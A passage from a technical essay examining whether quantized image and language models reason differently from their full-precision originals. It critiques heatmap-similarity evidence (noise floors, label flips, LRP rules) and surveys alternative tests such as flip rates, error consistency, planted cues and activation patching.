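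He explained the predictions for the same 120 people before and after this change and recorded how much the attribution for age moved. To find the noise floor, he re-ran each method on the original ages with a different random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws.

| Age groups | SHAP change, as a multiple of its noise floor | LIME change, as a multiple of its noise floor | People with a large SHAP change but the same label |
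|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 | 45% |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. A researcher who didn't compare LIME's changes with its noise floor would have seen nonzero changes in every condition and might have reported six effects.

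A ratio below 1 means that the effect of coarsening was smaller than the variation between two ordinary runs of LIME. It doesn't mean that coarsening had no effect, because Patel used the same seed before and after coarsening, which cancelled out much of the sampling noise, but used different seeds to measure the floor.

In the last column, "large" means larger than 95% of the changes that came from re-running SHAP. With ten groups of equal numbers, the typical change was only 0.0009, or about a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. SHAP could detect such changes, but few people would care about them. The order of the features hardly changed in any condition, and the three most important features usually stayed the same.

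The SHAP changes also don't show that SHAP was misleading, because the same trees received different ages. Patel proves that his SHAP results are exactly those of the unchanged forest on coarsened data. SHAP also satisfies completeness, so any change in the output has to appear somewhere in the map. LIME can absorb such a change in the constant term of its linear model, which may partly explain why it responded less. The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one kind of model, so its ratios don't carry over to image networks.

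Rabbi and colleagues report no noise floor for LIME. They also don't state how many altered copies of each photograph they used or whether both networks received the same copies. If both received the same copies, two identical networks would have had identical maps, so a low correlation must come from differences in the networks' outputs. If the copies differed, sampling noise also lowered the correlation.

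A standard formula from statistics estimates how much independent noise lowers a correlation:

observed correlation ≈ underlying correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated runs on the first and second networks, respectively. The table applies the formula to the 8-bit EfficientNet-B0, whose LIME maps correlated at 0.228 with the originals.

| If repeated runs correlate at | the underlying correlation is about |
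|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 |

The same result could therefore indicate a drastic change or a mild one. Noise alone doesn't easily explain why the correlation then fell to 0.109 at 4 bits, because re-running LIME should be about as noisy at 4 bits as at 8. But most of the drop occurred between full precision and 8 bits, where there is no baseline.

The published figures for ResNet18 give a rough baseline for LIME's noise. The 8-bit network's LIME maps had a correlation of 0.825 with the originals. Noise can only lower that figure, so repeated runs on the original or the 8-bit network must correlate at about 0.68 (0.825²) or more. The 4-bit maps had a correlation of 0.556 with the originals. If noise alone explained this, repeated runs on the 4-bit network would correlate at 0.45 or less, making LIME much noisier there even though the photographs and presumably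 the settings were the same. That could hardly happen unless the network's responses to hidden patches had changed. The drop is therefore good evidence of a change in the network, whether or not noise explains it.

Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP don't draw random samples, so sampling noise can't explain the Grad-CAM changes that Rabbi and colleagues found or any of the changes that Chung and colleagues found.

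### Which label does each map explain?

Quantization can change the label a network predicts for an input. If each heatmap is computed for the label its own network predicts, the original and quantized networks' maps for that input can be nearly opposite even though the network has hardly changed.

Grad-CAM adds up its weighted grids and then replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose that for the label "pizza" the totals in four regions of a photograph, before that last step, are

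(3, 1, −2, −1)

If the score for "steak" is the opposite of the score for "pizza", its totals are (−3, −1, 2, 1). After Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the two maps are

pizza: (3, 1, 0, 0)

steak: (0, 0, 2, 1)

Their correlation is −0.74, although both maps come from the same network and the same photograph.

This happens with any pair of opposite scores. Wherever one map is positive the other is zero, so their product is zero everywhere. If the maps have means ā and b̄ and standard deviations s(a) and s(b), their correlation is

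r = −āb̄ / (s(a)s(b))

which is negative unless one of the maps is blank.

Opposite scores are realistic in a network with two labels. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Raw scores are usually only approximately opposite. Each training step changes the final weights for the two labels by equal and opposite amounts, but the initial weights need not be opposite.

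A small rounding error can then flip the label and reverse the map. In the next example, the score for "pizza" is the sum of the four regions, and the network outputs "pizza" if the sum is positive.

| | Original network | Quantized network |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for "pizza" | (3, 1, −2, −1) | (2.7, 0.8, −2.4, −1.3) |
| Score for "pizza" | 1 | −0.2 |
| Label | pizza | steak |
| Grad-CAM map for "pizza" | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (2.7, 0.8, 0, 0) |
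| Grad-CAM map for the network's own label | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2.4, 1.3) |

The two networks' maps for "pizza" have a correlation above 0.99, while their maps for the label each one predicted have a correlation of −0.75. In both networks, the first two regions support pizza and the last two support steak, and rounding only changed which label scored higher.

Rabbi and colleagues report these average correlations for flipped inputs. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average among the networks.

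| | Food photographs | Vehicle photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | −0.626 to −0.051 | −0.358 to −0.108 |
| 4 bits | −0.593 to −0.185 | −0.337 to −0.173 |

A change of label could produce all of these values. If two maps each highlight a uniform area covering a share p of the image, and the areas don't overlap, their correlation is −p/(1 − p). This is −0.05 when each area covers 5% of the image and −0.61 when each covers 38%. The IoU of the top 20% of pixels would also be low, and the reported averages are generally below 0.12.

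The similarity between the 8-bit and 4-bit results also fits this explanation. If the label switched, the correlation would depend mainly on where the photograph contains evidence for each label, not on how coarse the rounding was. Rounding errors are 17 times as large at 4 bits, so if they had moved the evidence, one might expect it to have moved further than at 8 bits.

Label switches could explain why DenseNet161's 8-bit Grad-CAM correlations varied so much around their average of 0.977. If 1.5% of the images switched labels and had a correlation of −0.2, and the rest had a correlation of 0.995, the average would be 0.977 and the standard deviation 0.145, close to the published 0.147.

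This doesn't prove that the labels switched, since the maps would also not overlap if the evidence had really moved to another part of the photograph. But unrelated maps should have correlations around zero, or somewhat above it if both highlight the centre. The average correlations are below zero for every network, which suggests that one map is systematically weak where the other is strong. A switch of label would naturally explain this.

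The answer depends on which label the maps explained. Rabbi and colleagues say that Grad-CAM uses the score of the "target class", but not whether the target stayed the same when the label flipped. They used the original network's label for both networks when recording confidence in the deletion and insertion tests, but that choice applies to the confidence curves, not the maps. Some widely used Grad-CAM software explains the highest-scoring label unless the user chooses another. If Rabbi and colleagues kept the original label for both maps, the negative correlations would be strong evidence that the regions supporting that label had changed.

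Work on another network shows how close decisions can be when labels flip. *qZACH-ViT* reports 240 changed labels in 964,920 comparisons. The paper notes that in every case the original label had led by no more than twice the largest change in any score. This must be true, because the gap between two scores can't shrink by more than that. The more informative figure is the largest change itself, about 0.16, which means that every flipped label had led by at most 0.32. However, the paper compared a network trained with simulated rounding to its 8-bit version, so the result leaves out most of the difference between full precision and 8 bits.

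Keeping the label fixed is easy. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked two small language models through five rounds of training and always explained the correct label for the same 500 texts, so a change in the explained label can't account for the changes he found.

In one of his experiments, 80% of the training texts began with a marker that gave away the label. The marker's share of the total attribution peaked around the third round. Training with markers also lowered accuracy on texts without them. On one task, one model's best accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% when it trained without markers. The lower accuracy supports the maps, because we would expect it if the model had come to depend on the marker. There is no comparable check for the flipped photographs.

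### Could rounding have changed every score equally?

Adding the same amount to every class score changes each label's map but not the decision. To see how this might apply to quantization, write the scores of a network with two labels as

z(pizza) = m + d/2

z(steak) = m − d/2

where m is the average of the scores and d is the difference between them. The label depends only on d, but a map for "pizza" explains m + d/2. Suppose that m = x₁ + x₂ and d = 2x₁, and that rounding changes m to x₁ + 3x₂. The gradient map for "pizza" changes from (2, 1) to (2, 3), so x₂ overtakes x₁ as the most important input. The decision still depends only on x₁.

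This explanation competes with the one based on a switched label. If the two scores are exact opposites, m is always zero, and errors from earlier layers cancel out of it. The closer the scores are to being opposites, the more easily a switched label can reverse the map, and the smaller a shared change can be. A shared change is therefore more plausible in the networks that Chung and colleagues studied, which choose among 1,000 labels.

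A shared change in the scores is also unlikely to explain the largest changes that Rabbi and colleagues found, which were in LIME maps. LIME normally explains probabilities, which a shared change doesn't affect. It could still explain the Grad-CAM changes. Neither study reports maps of the difference between scores, which would settle the question.

### Stable maps that should not reassure

Chung and colleagues call LRP the most robust of their three methods because its maps changed the least, but the maps could also have changed the least because LRP is the least responsive to changes in the model. Which explanation is right depends on the LRP rule they used, and they don't specify it.

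An attribution rule can hide a changed answer. Suppose a unit has two inputs that contribute 5.0 and −4.9, so the total is 0.1, and a positive total means "yes". If rounding changes the second contribution to −5.1, the total becomes −0.1 and the answer changes to "no". The z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions, gives the first input all the relevance in both cases. The basic LRP rule divides each contribution by the total, so the shares change from 50 and −49 to −50 and 51.

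The z⁺ rule loses even more information in networks with many layers. Sixt and colleagues tested this by starting the backward pass from two unrelated sets of random relevance scores. In a network with six layers, the z⁺ rule turned them into almost the same pattern, with a typical cosine similarity above 0.999999. If Chung and colleagues used this rule or a similar one, the stability of their LRP maps is weak evidence that quantization left the model's reasoning unchanged, though it would be stronger evidence if they used the basic rule.

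Some researchers see the same property as an advantage. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied a family of rules that handles positive and negative contributions separately:

share of input b = (1 + β) × (w_b z_b)⁺ / Σ(wz)⁺ − β × (w_b z_b)⁻ / Σ(wz)⁻

Here w_b z_b is the contribution of input b, and the ⁺ and ⁻ signs keep only positive or only negative contributions. Setting β to 0 gives the z⁺ rule. Doubling all the weights doubles the top and bottom of each fraction, so the shares don't change, whereas a gradient would double. They prove that the size of the weights doesn't affect how large the map's values can be. In their view, this makes the rules robust and explains why LRP maps change so little when researchers randomize a network's weights.

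Their result may be part of the explanation, but it limits only the size of the map's values, not their pattern. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity ignore overall size, so this limit alone can't explain why they stay high. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation for the pattern. Several methods, including the z⁺ rule and guided backpropagation, filter out negative values during the backward pass, which makes their maps line up with the input image. The maps then look sensible but change little when the weights change.

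The z⁺ rule can also change a map when the network's behaviour hasn't changed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a test in which parts of the image have no connection to the output. Adding a specially designed layer to VGG19 left its outputs the same, but the rule then assigned nearly all the relevance to the unconnected parts.

A simpler such change is to add a feature h to a score twice, with weights of 10 and −10. The two terms always cancel, but the z⁺ rule ignores the negative one. If h is 1 and the rest of the score is a single contribution of 1, h therefore receives 10/11 of the relevance. With this rule, whether the map changes is only weak evidence of whether the reasoning changed.

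A similarity measure can be insensitive too. The quantized networks in *qZACH-ViT* produce maps of 196 patches, and the maps before and after conversion to 8 bits had an average cosine similarity of 0.999955. But when the researcher replaced all of a network's weights with random values, the maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals.

| | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
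|---|---|---|---|
| After conversion to 8 bits | 0.999955 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| After replacing all weights with random values | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |

Cosine similarity is high here because the patch values are all positive and vary little. If two maps have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is

1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

If the values typically vary by 20% around the mean, this gives 0.96. The other two measures clearly separate the converted network from the random one, since unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top patches. Both support the claim that conversion preserved the maps, although the original network in this comparison already simulated the rounding.

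### Do the deletion and insertion scores settle it?

Rabbi and colleagues also computed deletion and insertion scores for each network's own maps. They filled deleted pixels with black and started insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| | Grad-CAM, full precision | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, full precision | LIME, INT4 |
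|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.110 | 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.425 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.312 | 0.293 | 0.056 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.243 | 0.291 | 0.156 | 0.141 |

They say that the gap stays almost unchanged, and use DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM as their example. That is fair for Grad-CAM on most of the networks, but not for LIME, where VGG19's gap fell by about a fifth, ResNet18's fell by about a third, and MobileNetV2's more than doubled.

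VGG19's gap shrank mainly because its LIME deletion score rose from 0.438 to 0.514. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest did less damage to the 4-bit network, more likely because LIME became worse at finding the regions that matter than because the network became more tolerant of missing regions. Greater tolerance would probably have raised the Grad-CAM deletion score too, but that score hardly changed (0.607 and 0.605).

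Rabbi and colleagues conclude from the supposedly steady gap that quantization "does not noticeably change the features responsible for the original predictions". But they also conclude that quantization can substantially alter how a network reaches its decisions. These claims seem to contradict each other, and the first doesn't follow from the test.

The test uses each network's own map on that network, so it measures faithfulness, not whether two networks use the same features. In the earlier example, one bird classifier uses only the head and the other uses only the branch. The first classifier's map ranks the patches head, wing, branch, and the second's ranks them branch, wing, head.

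| | Gap on the head network | Gap on the branch network |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the head network | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Map of the branch network | −0.67 | 0.67 |

Each network's own map has a gap of 0.67, so comparing only these two numbers would show no change, even though the networks use none of the same evidence. Testing each map on the other network would reveal the difference, but Rabbi and colleagues don't report such a test.

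The gap can also stay the same when the maps differ but the reasoning has not changed. For example, if a network depends equally on the head and the wing, the maps (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) have the same gap but a correlation of only 0.5.

Elsewhere, Rabbi and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two claims. They say that a 4-bit network's explanations may lose fidelity to the original network's explanations but remain faithful, meaning causally relevant to the 4-bit network's own predictions. This is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that the features responsible for the predictions hardly changed.

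Stable maps also aren't necessarily good at finding the regions that matter. DenseNet161's LIME maps were the most stable of all, with a correlation of 0.987 at 8 bits, but their gap at full precision was only 0.110, less than a third of Grad-CAM's on the same network.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| LIME maps of the two networks differ no more than repeated runs on one network | No detectable change |
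| They differ much more than repeated runs do | The networks respond differently when patches are hidden |
| Maps for each network's own label differ, but maps for a fixed label match | The balance between labels tipped, with no sign that the evidence moved |
| Maps for a single score differ, but maps for the difference between scores match | Rounding changed something that doesn't affect the decision |
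| Maps for the difference between scores differ, using a method without random sampling | The networks are different functions near this input, though perhaps only for unrealistic images |
| Maps match, but they match those of a random network just as well | No conclusion about the reasoning |
| Each network's own map has the same deletion and insertion scores | The maps are about equally faithful, whether or not the networks use the same evidence |

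The clearest published sign of changed reasoning is the drop in ResNet18's LIME similarity between 8 and 4 bits. LIME measures how the output responds when patches of the image are greyed out, and noise can't easily explain the drop. But photographs with grey patches are unusual inputs, so the drop doesn't show whether the network also treats ordinary photographs differently.

EfficientNet-B0's maps changed more, but the case is less certain. Its low LIME similarity at 8 bits can't be interpreted without a noise floor. Its Grad-CAM correlation of 0.670 isn't due to sampling, and a few flipped labels couldn't lower the average that far. The remaining explanations are a change shared by both scores and a real change in the evidence.

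For DenseNet161, the LIME results are fairly good evidence that little changed. LIME depends only on the network's outputs, and EfficientNet-B0's low scores on the same photographs show that the photographs alone don't make LIME maps match. Stable LRP maps would be weaker evidence unless the researchers named the LRP rule they used and showed that its maps change when the network does.

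## Which tests could show that a quantized model decides differently?

Changing the input and recording how both networks respond gives more direct evidence about their reasoning than comparing heatmaps. A check that takes less work is to run both networks on the same unaltered images and compare their labels one by one.

### Comparing labels one input at a time

Accuracy can hide changed answers because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Suppose a fraction *a* of all answers changes from right to wrong and a fraction *b* changes from wrong to right. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that the flip rate is then *a* + *b*, while accuracy changes by *b* − *a*.

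Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured the accuracy and flip rate of language models under six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but the flip rate reached 13.6%. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused a negligible number of flips.

Nearly as many answers become right as become wrong, even though a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can change to another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin, the difference in probability between a model's two highest-scoring options. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so small errors change them more often. In a 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed on a broad knowledge test. If the model had started with 650 right answers out of 1,000,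 about 33 of those would change, along with about 46 of the wrong ones. If half of the 46 became right, 56 answers would flip between right and wrong, but accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

Image classifiers behave similarly. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) compared networks with their 8-bit versions on 7,854 photographs. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed the labels of 4.07% of the photographs (about 320), while accuracy fell by 0.15 points. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. The remaining changes, about a third of the total, replaced one wrong label with another, which Dutta and colleagues don't count as a flip.

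The number of flips also needs to be compared with how often two models quantized by the same procedure disagree. Rane made two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 by the same procedure but with different sets of 256 calibration images, and they disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs. Many of the flips therefore depend on the choice of calibration images.

Every 8-bit version of EfficientNet-B0 lost at least 9 points of accuracy and changed about 17% or more of the labels. This network's heatmaps changed the most in the studies by Rabbi and colleagues and by Kerkouri and colleagues, so its predictions may have changed there too. However, Rane rounded activations as well as weights, which Rabbi and colleagues did not, so the figures don't apply to their network.

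### Are the flips more than noise?

Small rounding errors should mostly change close decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes this with a simple model, in which quantization adds a random error ε to the original margin m. If ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 16% when the margin equals σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.1% at 3σ. In tests on two reward models, which score answers written by other models, 96–98% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

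The ResNet-50 flips fit this pattern when quantization preserved accuracy. In at least 90% of random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped photograph, the flipped one had the smaller original margin. In a typical case, the original network scored "golden retriever" at 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" at 0.12, while an 8-bit version scored them at 0.12 and 0.16.

Flips like these are weak evidence of a new strategy. A network that had started to rely on the branch instead of the bird should also change some high-confidence labels, at least on photographs where the two cues disagree. Low-margin images can still help detect a change. Rane picked the 200 images that had the smallest margins before quantization. One 8-bit ResNet-50 changed the labels of 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images.

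### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate networks agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with error consistency. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the errors were independent, the networks would both be right or both be wrong on a share

c(expected) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the images. Error consistency compares the observed share with this value:

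κ = (c(observed) − c(expected)) / (1 − c(expected))

For two networks with 90% accuracy, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On 1,000 images, the possible results include these:

| Errors in common | Images on which both are right or both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 80 | 960 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 820 | 0 |
| 0 | 800 | −0.11 |

A high κ does not prove that two networks use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list but work differently. They also found that errors were more consistent between convolutional networks of different designs than between people. A useful baseline for a quantized network is therefore the κ between the original and a separately trained network.

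They go too far in interpreting κ = 0 as proof that the strategies differ. If every error came from random noise that affected all images equally, two noisy copies of one network would also have a κ of about 0.

Both measures depend on the images tested. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two classifiers, each 94% accurate, that must agree on at least 88% of the test data but agree on only 45% of all possible inputs. The paper measures agreement across possible inputs by sampling at random from each feature's full range. This works for data with a few features, but photographs must be varied more carefully.

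A quantized model can also give the same answers for different reasons. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, studied a 4-bit model that answers questions about pictures. Quantization changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, but it could still move the scores for "yes" and "no" towards those the model gives when average values replace the picture. This suggests that the model depended less on what the picture showed.

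### Exchanging the maps

If the original and quantized networks have different heatmaps, testing each map on both networks can help explain why. The test has five steps:

1. Compute both networks' maps for the same photograph and the same target class.
2. Mark the top 20% of pixels in each map. Call the region from the full-precision map F and the region from the quantized map Q.
3. Replace F with a fill-in value and run both networks on the result.
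4. Do the same with Q, and then with a random region of equal size.
5. Record how far each network's score for the target class, minus its score for the main alternative, falls each time.

Write Δ(n, R) for the fall in network n when region R disappears. The quantity of interest is

D = [Δ(full, F) − Δ(full, Q)] − [Δ(quantized, F) − Δ(quantized, Q)]

It is zero when both networks depend more on F than on Q, and by the same amount. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, F covers a bird's head and Q covers its wing.

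| Case | Network | Fall without F (head) | Fall without Q (wing) | Fall without a random region | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effects | Full-precision | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| | Quantized | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | |
| Opposite effects | Full-precision | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| | Quantized | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | |
| Misleading map | Full-precision | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| | Quantized | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |

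If the effects are equal, the head and the wing matter equally to both networks, and the maps differ only because each map ranks a different part higher. If the effects are opposite, the networks depend on different parts of the bird. If the map is misleading, both networks depend on the head, and the quantized network's map highlights a region that matters no more than a random one. Heo and colleagues found much the same pattern in a network they had trained to produce false maps.

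In the first two cases, each network loses 0.40 when its own region is removed, so these deletion scores don't distinguish the two cases.

The test can miss redundant evidence. A network that can use either the head or the wing loses nothing when only one is removed, so it is worth removing F and Q together as well. If the regions overlap, it is also worth removing just the parts they don't share. Filling in the removed regions creates unusual images, so a result that depends on the fill-in colour shows little about ordinary photographs.

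Interpreting D also requires a noise floor. Running the test on two versions quantized with the same method and precision, but different calibration images, shows how large D can be when only the images differ. Even if D is reliably close to zero, the two networks may use different properties of the head.

### Changing one property at a time

To find out which property matters, researchers can change it and leave the rest of the image alone. A silhouette keeps an object's outline but removes its colour and texture. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. If a network labels it "cat", that counts as a shape decision, and "elephant" counts as a texture decision. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the standard score:

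shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose that, on 1,280 cue-conflict images, the original network makes 300 shape decisions and 500 texture decisions, and the quantized one makes 200 shape decisions and 500 texture decisions. Shape bias falls from 38% to 29%, but the quantized network does not follow texture any more often than before. It has become worse at recognising shapes, and it gives 100 more images some third label, which the score leaves out. The counts are therefore worth reporting alongside the score. Some cue-conflict images are also flawed because they retain outlines from the object that should supply only texture.

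There is some evidence that quantization changes which cues models rely on. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) measured how much models that link images with text rely on misleading cues, such as a snowy background for a wolf. This reliance rose by 2.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, and by 12.5% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. With a method that rotates the activations before rounding them, reliance did not change significantly at 8 bits but still rose by 3.7% with 4-bit weights.

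Noise could explain part of such a result. These measures usually compare accuracy on images whose background fits the label with accuracy on images whose background conflicts with it. Conflicting images tend to have smaller margins, so rounding errors change more of their predictions. If the network got most of them right before quantization, most of these changes are new mistakes, and the accuracy gap widens even if the background's influence has not grown.

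Pairs of edited photographs avoid this problem. One could put the same wolf on snow and on grass, and measure how much the background changes the difference between the "wolf" and "dog" scores. If the average change is 1.0 in the original network and 2.0 in the quantized one, the background has more influence on the quantized network. Random errors would cancel out over many pairs, but not in a comparison of accuracies.

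### Planting a cue

Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data and confirm that the network has learned to use it, so they know what the network relies on before they look at any heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

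To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how many labels changed to the marked class. They treated the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% changed. In normal networks, the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

They then tested whether heatmaps showed the same thing. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Every test image contained the tag.

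| Task and method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hand X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but often also when it didn't. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal map better for the network that ignored the tag. Blank areas probably account for some of the similarity because they raise SSIM, but that doesn't make the maps better at distinguishing the two networks. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on the blurred background.

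In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network for use. For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not participants had been told about possible cues. It fell to 2 only for participants who had been told and who saw a concept-based explanation, which measures how much the output depends on a property that the user names.

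Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can help confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects, but not discover an unknown one. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different scoring method to argue that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

Researchers could use the same design to test quantization by training a network to rely on a tag, quantizing it, and counting again how many labels change when the tag is added. If adding the tag changed 92% of labels before quantization and 60% after, that would show without a heatmap that the quantized network relies on the tag less. The images Yona and Greenfeld built, which contain two objects but only one that decides the label, would serve the same purpose.

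Planted cues could also calibrate heatmap comparisons. Researchers could compare heatmaps within several pairs of networks whose reliance on a cue differs by a known amount, and within several pairs whose reliance is the same. This would show how much less similar the maps become when the reasoning changes. Researchers could then interpret a drop in correlation from 0.99 to 0.80, at least for that heatmap method and that kind of cue.

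### Looking inside the network

Singh and Sajjad compared the neurons of quantized language models with those of the 16-bit originals. They used yes/no questions and integrated gradients to find salient neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of each model. They counted a neuron as salient if its attribution for some input exceeded 80% of the highest attribution in its layer.

| Model | Salient neurons, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
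|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

They also counted dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, and pairs of neurons with a correlation above 0.8. The share of dead neurons hardly changed. Phi-2 had 907,352 highly correlated pairs at 16 bits and 781,583 at 4 bits, while Llama-2-7B had slightly more at 4 bits than at 16.

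Counts like these can stay the same when the neurons being counted change. Llama-2-7B had almost as many salient neurons at 8 bits as at 16, but the number fell from 66 to 52 in its first block and rose from 1,198 to 1,209 in its middle block. The counts can also fail to reveal serious damage. The 8-bit Phi-2 that lost 17% on movie reviews had practically the same share of dead neurons as the original.

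Interventions go further by changing an internal value and observing the output. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two versions of an input, then copies the activation of one component from the first run into the second. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) measures the result as a percentage of the original output recovered. To study quantization, one can give both models the same input and copy values from the full-precision model into the quantized one:

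recovery = (patched score − quantized score) / (full-precision score − quantized score)

If the scores are 2.0 at full precision, 0.5 after quantization and 1.7 after patching, the component accounts for 80% of the loss on that input.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) patches attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in Qwen3-4B, a small language model with quantized activations. It patches a head's whole output, only its attention pattern (which words it takes information from), or only its values (the information it passes on from those words). Comparing the results can show whether quantization has disturbed the attention pattern or the values.

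Patching needs controls, because inserting almost any full-precision value might help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies unquantized models, requires a patch to work better than both the same patch at randomly chosen heads and a patch using values from a prompt with unrelated words.

Rane did a similar experiment on image classifiers by returning one type of operation at a time to full precision. In ResNet-50, restoring every quantized operation repaired 97% of the flips, and restoring only the additions that merge skip connections repaired 61%, more than any other single type. But switching to different calibration images, with no operations restored, repaired 41%. Without that comparison, the additions would have seemed responsible for far more of the damage.

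These experiments identify where a difference arises, but restoring the original prediction doesn't show that the quantized network had used different evidence. Rounding errors in one layer could change the prediction for an input near the decision boundary without changing which features the network relies on.

Internal differences can also leave behaviour unchanged. Doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights doubles its activation. Halving its outgoing weights then cancels the effect on later neurons, so the network's output stays the same for every input. If the neuron's activation never exceeded 0.08 before the change, a threshold of 0.1 would classify it as dead then but could classify it as active afterwards.
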